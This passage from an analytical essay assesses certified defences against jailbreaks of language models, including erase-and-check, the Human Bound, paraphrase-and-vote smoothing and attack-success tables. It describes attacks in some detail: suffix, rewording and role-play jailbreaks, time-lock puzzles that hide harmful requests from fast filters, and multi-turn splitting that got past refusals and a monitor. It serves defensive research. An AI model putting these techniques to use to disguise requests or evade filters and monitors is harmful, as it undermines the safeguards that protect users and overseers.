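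Let $Q$ be the reworded request. As with the misspelt "p1ck" earlier, if the base filter flags $Q$, the guarantee covers $Q$ and any allowed insertions into it. If the filter labels $Q$ safe, Theorem 1 provides no guarantee, though erase-and-check may still catch $Q$ if the filter flags a shortened version.

A defender can measure how often a filter recognises rewordings, but the result is an average over wordings that the attacker didn't choose. Karne's four guard models, for example, caught between 15% and 59% of indirectly worded requests. One check of $P$ shows whether the filter is guaranteed to catch $P$ with any added tokens up to the limit, but a defender has to check a rewording $Q$ itself to find out whether the filter recognises it. If a filter catches 90% of rewordings and its misses are independent, an attacker who tries ten of them has a 65% chance of getting at least one through.

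*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) gives an example of a guard model that assigns inconsistent safety scores to two sentences with the same meaning. The paper studies paraphrases of a language model's answers, but filters for users' requests could easily have the same weakness. The paper proposes training guards to score all paraphrases in a set consistently. This might help a filter recognise many more rewordings, but it wouldn't guarantee anything about a wording outside the set.

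### Rewordings that a defender can undo

The proof doesn't really depend on deletion. It works for any change that the defender can reverse by going through a list of possibilities.

Suppose the attacker may replace words only with synonyms from a fixed list, and every swap on the list can be reversed. The defender can then run the filter on every version of the incoming prompt that these swaps can produce, and flag the prompt if the filter labels any of them harmful. One of the versions is $P$, so the guarantee still holds. This is an inference from Theorem 1 and not a published result, although Kumar and colleagues mention earlier text classifiers with certificates against synonym swaps.

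With five synonyms for each word, an eight-word prompt has 741 versions in which at most two words change, and about 1.7 million if all eight can. The procedure would also cause some false alarms. For example, someone helping a neighbour buy a lock might type "Tell me how to choose my neighbour's lock", which becomes a harmful request when "choose" is replaced with its synonym "pick".

A synonym list still wouldn't cover the question about next door's house, which has a different grammatical structure. To cover paraphrases in general, the defender would need to list every way of saying the same thing.

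### How few words make a request harmful

Dropping the list and certifying against any replacement of up to $r$ words would force the detector to flag harmless requests. For example, replacing "pick" with "paint" turns the lock request into "Tell me how to paint my neighbour's lock". The paraphrase differs from the request in all eight words, so a radius large enough to include it would include every eight-word sentence, and a detector with that certificate would have to flag them all.

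Chen and colleagues turn this into a general limit, which they call the Human Bound. Imagine an ideal judge who always knows whether a text is harmful. Let $K$ be the smallest number of tokens whose information has to disappear before the request stops being harmful. An attacker can remove that information by changing $K$ tokens, so the largest radius within which the judge's verdict stays "harmful" satisfies

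$$R \le K - 1.$$

The bound applies to the ideal judge. A real detector can have a larger certified radius, but only by flagging some text that the judge would label harmless.

Chen and colleagues estimated $K$ by hand for the 50 AdvBench requests in their experiments. The average bound, $K-1$, was 2.12 tokens, so about three tokens carry the harmful meaning of a typical request. Their best detector's average radius of 2.02 is close to that limit. On requests this short, a better detector or proof could increase the radius very little without causing more false alarms.

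The estimate may even be too high. The paper's example of $K = 2$ is a request that needs both a harmful action and a target to be unsafe. Removing either one would make the request safe, so by the paper's own definition $K$ should be 1. The bound would then be zero, as it is for the lock request, where changing "pick" is sufficient. The paper doesn't describe how $K$ was counted in each case, so it is hard to know how much this affects the average.

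Random masking leads to the same limit by another route. If the detector hides each token with probability $\beta$, all $K$ critical tokens disappear together in a share $\beta^K$ of the copies, and a sensible filter won't flag those copies. The score of the original request is therefore at most $1 - \beta^K$. Putting this into the masking bound from the previous section, the certificate for $r$ replaced tokens requires

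$$\beta^r - \beta^K \ge \theta.$$

Since the threshold $\theta$ is positive, $r$ has to be smaller than $K$.

In principle, a certificate can cover more token changes when the prompt is longer. When Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times, an attacker had to spoil every copy, and the average Human Bound rose to 14.6. But the noise then became the tighter constraint. For random replacement at $\beta = 0.25$, no detector of this kind could have certified more than 7.96 tokens on average, and theirs certified 6.62.

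They conclude that the number of changed tokens is a poor measure of the distance between texts, and that future certificates may need a measure based on meaning. This measure would have to put the paraphrase close to the original and "paint my neighbour's lock" far from it. A language model could estimate this distance, but an attacker could then look for texts on which the estimate is wrong.

### A theoretical limit on prompt filters

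An extreme form of rewording uses cryptography to hide a harmful request in a prompt so that no fast filter can find it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses this technique to prove that some language models can't have an effective prompt filter.

Their construction relies on a time-lock puzzle, a problem that anyone can solve, but only by doing a fixed and large number of steps one after another. A standard example is computing

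$$r^{2^t} \bmod n,$$

where $n$ is the product of two large primes. Someone who knows the primes has a shortcut. Everyone else, as far as anyone knows, has to square $t$ times in a row, and extra processors don't help. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker creates a puzzle, gets the solution through the shortcut, and uses it as a key to encrypt a harmful request. Puzzle and ciphertext together look like random bits.
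2. A language model that writes ordinary, innocent prompts needs random bits to choose each token. The attacker supplies these bits instead, and gets a prompt that reads like any other.
3. The target model works backwards from the text to the bits, spends the time to solve the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

A filter that runs much faster than the target model can't solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish these prompts from innocent ones. Any such filter that allows innocent prompts will also allow these.

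This is compatible with Theorem 1 of erase-and-check. The disguised prompt doesn't contain $P$ as text, and deleting tokens cannot decrypt it, so it falls under the case where the base filter labels $Q$ safe.

The result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which most cryptographers believe, and that the filter is much faster than the model, as a practical filter would be. It also assumes that the filter lacks full access to the model's weights and internal workings, so it does not cover the probes that Google runs on Gemini's internal states, described earlier.

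The weak point of the argument is the target model, which Ball and colleagues build to search for hidden puzzles and follow what it finds. They accept that this behaviour may be contrived, but reply that vulnerabilities in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them. They also prove versions of the result for a model that cooperates with the attacker through a secret or public key. In those versions, a filter fails even if it has as much time as the model, as long as it can't break the encryption.

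From this they conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. The theorem supports this as a claim about all possible models, but it doesn't show that any model in use has prompts like these, or that a filter for an ordinary chatbot must fail. It rules out a general proof that a fast filter will catch every harmful prompt, whatever model it protects. A proof for a fast filter therefore has to restrict the attacks, as the one for erase-and-check does, or assume something about the model.

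Filters that edit prompts face a similar obstacle. Ball and colleagues show that if a suitable watermark (a hidden statistical mark in a text) can survive some class of edits, an attacker can hide instructions that survive the same edits, again for a specially built model. Whether paraphrasing would remove these instructions therefore depends on whether such a watermark can survive paraphrasing.

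### Old tests on rewritten prompts

Erase-and-check can still stop reworded prompts in practice if the base filter recognises them. In the 2024 JailbreakBench tests, Chao and colleagues ran it on 100 harmful requests with $d = 20$ and Llama Guard as the filter. They reused prompts from attacks on the same models without a defence, including attacks that had failed. The attacker therefore didn't adapt to the defence, and the researchers call this possibly the simplest type of evaluation.

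Two of the four attacks added a suffix. GCG puts its suffix after the bare request, while the random-search attack combines a suffix with a long hand-written template. PAIR has a language model rewrite the request, and the fourth attack is a popular role-play template. The table gives attack success rates without a defence and with erase-and-check:

| Attack | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
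|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 80% → 17% | 3% → 1% | 47% → 3% | 4% → 2% |
| Random search with template | 89% → 24% | 90% → 25% | 93% → 8% | 78% → 10% |
| PAIR | 69% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 71% → 2% | 34% → 1% |
| Role-play template | 90% → 1% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

Erase-and-check stopped nearly all of PAIR's rewritten prompts, even though its certificate doesn't cover them. It did worse against GCG, the attack it was designed to stop.

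An attack can still succeed against a certified method in two ways. It may fall outside the certified set, as the random-search prompts probably did, since deleting 20 tokens from the end doesn't uncover a request that sits inside a long template. Or the filter may miss the bare request, and then that request has no certificate. If the GCG suffixes were at most 20 tokens long, the 17% on Vicuna means that the filter missed at least 17 of the 100 requests with nothing added.

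Llama Guard may have missed so many harmful prompts because the benchmark's instructions were to judge the model's reply, not the user's request. If the benchmark applied these instructions the same way inside erase-and-check, each shortened prompt would have gone to the chatbot first, and Llama Guard would have flagged it only if the chatbot's answer was harmful. A safety-trained chatbot tends to refuse the bare request. Llama Guard would rate that refusal as safe, so the one check that the whole proof depends on would not flag the request.

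That would also explain the success against PAIR. A fluent prompt often still works with a few words missing from the end, so Llama Guard would be given many harmful answers and need to flag only one. A GCG suffix tends to stop working after a few deletions, so there would be fewer harmful answers to flag. This explanation is a guess based on the printed instructions, but it fits the pattern better than the idea that the filter reads only requests.

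### The 2026 audit

Pratap and colleagues reached a much less favourable result in August 2026. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, mostly fluent role-play, invented personas, hypothetical scenarios and paraphrases, and tested them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The table gives attack success rates as percentages. Semantic smoothing, a defence by Ji and colleagues, rewords the prompt several times and takes a vote.

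| Model | No defence | Erase-and-check | SmoothLLM | Semantic smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 11 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Phi-4 | 24 | 20 | 38 | 32 |
| Granite 4.1 | 56 | 43 | 49 | 62.5 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 13.33 | 13.16 | 15.17 | 16.00 |

They ran erase-and-check in suffix mode with erase lengths of 10%, 30% and 50% of the prompt, about 40, 118 and 198 tokens on average. The mean success rate was 13.16% at all three lengths. They had predicted this before looking at the data because a reworded attack has no suffix to remove. They conclude that the attack is not confined to any one region of the prompt.

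The first half of that reasoning is right, and follows from the proof without any experiment. The conclusion goes too far, because they deleted tokens only from the end. Many role-play prompts open with a long story, and deleting from the end can't separate that opening from a plain request in the middle or at the end. Testing whether the harmful part can be isolated would require deleting tokens from the front as well, or checking every substring.

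Results on individual models also changed more than the mean did. Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without any defence, so erase-and-check could not improve their results. On the other two, successful attacks fell from 80 to 63 out of 200, though this drop could be chance. Successful attacks on Gemma, DeepSeek and OLMo rose by 16 in total, which offset almost all of the drop.

Erase-and-check can't have caused those rises if it worked as published. It either blocks a prompt or passes it to the model unchanged, so it can't turn a refusal into a harmful answer. Some of the difference could come from models answering differently each time. The same audit tested a perplexity filter that also only blocks prompts. Its perplexity test never fired in 3,000 records, yet the attack success rate on Gemma went from 0% to 5% with the filter in place.

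Chance is unlikely to explain DeepSeek's result. If its underlying success rate had been the same in both runs, all 11 successes would have occurred in the run with the defence only about once in 2,700 times. A difference in the set-up seems more plausible, such as a program that sends the model a shortened prompt instead of the original.

The audit's count of failures suggests a similar problem. In 283 of the 1,800 erase-and-check records, every shortened version is marked "unsafe", yet Pratap and colleagues count 91 of these as attacks that the defence missed. Under the published rule, a single unsafe version is enough to block the prompt. If "unsafe" was the filter's verdict, the defence should have blocked all 91, and the success rate would have been about 8.1% instead of 13.16%. That would be nearly two fifths below the undefended rate, on attacks that the method's guarantee does not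 cover.

In the remaining 84% of records, the filter labelled every version "safe". This would be expected if the filter didn't recognise the wording, because deleting more tokens would then uncover nothing it recognised. The audit is therefore decent evidence that a filter can miss most public jailbreak prompts, but weak evidence about how much erase-and-check helps when the filter recognises them.

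SmoothLLM's mean of 15.17% is easier to interpret, because SmoothLLM changes the model's input and so could increase attack success. Most of the increase came from Phi-4, where attack success rose from 24% to 38%. Pratap and colleagues suggest that typos disrupt the surface features that trigger a refusal but leave the meaning intact. That is plausible for a model already close to complying. But the result has a p-value of about 0.03, not corrected for multiple comparisons, and is the largest increase among 30 comparisons, so it needs to be replicated.

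The audit also tried splitting requests over four turns, with a monitor that read the conversation after each turn and could stop it. Across 6,000 conversations, 42.1% ended in a harmful answer, and the monitor raised an alarm in only 12.1% of those. Splitting requests clearly got past the refusals of DeepSeek, which had refused every single-turn prompt but gave a harmful answer in 75.7% of its conversations. The audit did not run the multi-turn test without the monitor, so the monitor's effect on the success rate is unknown.

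### Defences that paraphrase and vote

A defender can reword a request that an attacker has already reworded. Semantic smoothing changes each copy of the prompt in one of seven ways: correcting the spelling, changing verb tenses, swapping in synonyms, translating, summarising, paraphrasing or reformatting.

Rewording can work as a defence when it removes the text that disguises a harmful request. A summary of a long role-play prompt, for example, may leave out most of the story and keep the request, which the model then refuses. But the rewording has to preserve the meaning of harmless prompts, and a method that does this well will tend to preserve the meaning of harmful ones too. In the audit, 192 of 1,200 conversations with semantic smoothing ended in a harmful answer, and attacks succeeded more often on both models that were already vulnerable.

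Even very light rewording can block many attacks when the attacker doesn't expect it. In JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues also tested a defence that replaces each word with a synonym 5% of the time, with no vote. PAIR's success rate on Vicuna fell from 69% to 22%, and the random-search attack succeeded at most 5% of the time on any of the four models. This defence has no certificate, but it did better than erase-and-check against the random-search attack.

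To see why a proof is missing, compare paraphrasing with random masking. Let $\rho$ be the overlap between the random copies of $P$ and the random copies of $Q$, meaning the share of probability that the two collections have in common. For any filter, the average verdicts then satisfy

$$g(Q) \ge g(P) - (1 - \rho).$$

With masking, $\rho$ is exactly $\beta^r$ when $r$ tokens differ, which gives the masking bound. The defender therefore knows $\rho$ in advance for every possible attack. With paraphrasing, $\rho$ depends on how a language model rewrites text that the attacker chose. Nobody can calculate it for all rewordings, and it is probably close to zero for most of them, because the model rarely rewrites two long prompts into exactly the same text.

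The overlap is complete when a rewriting rule always turns both texts into the same text. Converting prompts to lower case does this when they differ only in capital letters, so a filter that reads only lower-case text has a perfect certificate against changes of capitalisation. A paraphraser that did the same for prompts with the same meaning would solve the problem, but it would have to recognise every pair of texts that ask for the same thing.

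Lin and colleagues scramble each copy before rewording it. Their guarantee avoids the overlap by assuming that, for the attack in question, the refusal rate rises from zero by at least a fixed amount $L$ for each unit of text altered. With ten copies, a 95% target and 10% of the text altered, their formula requires the refusal rate to rise by about nine percentage points for each further percentage point of text altered. A fragile GCG suffix might meet this condition, but a fluent rewording may not. If the rise on Phi-4 was real, alterations can even lower the refusal rate.

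They also consider whether the rewording repairs the damage from the scrambling. They argue that the two shouldn't cancel out, because scrambling affects a few words while paraphrasing works on the whole prompt. But understanding the whole prompt may be what lets a paraphraser restore a persuasive story with a few misspelt words.

Even a unanimous vote doesn't cover reworded requests. Pratap and colleagues calculate that if all seven copies of a prompt lead to refusals, the true refusal rate for that prompt is above 59%, with 95% confidence. This would confirm that the vote on the submitted prompt wasn't luck, but the bound doesn't apply to the attacker's next wording, which may get a different vote.
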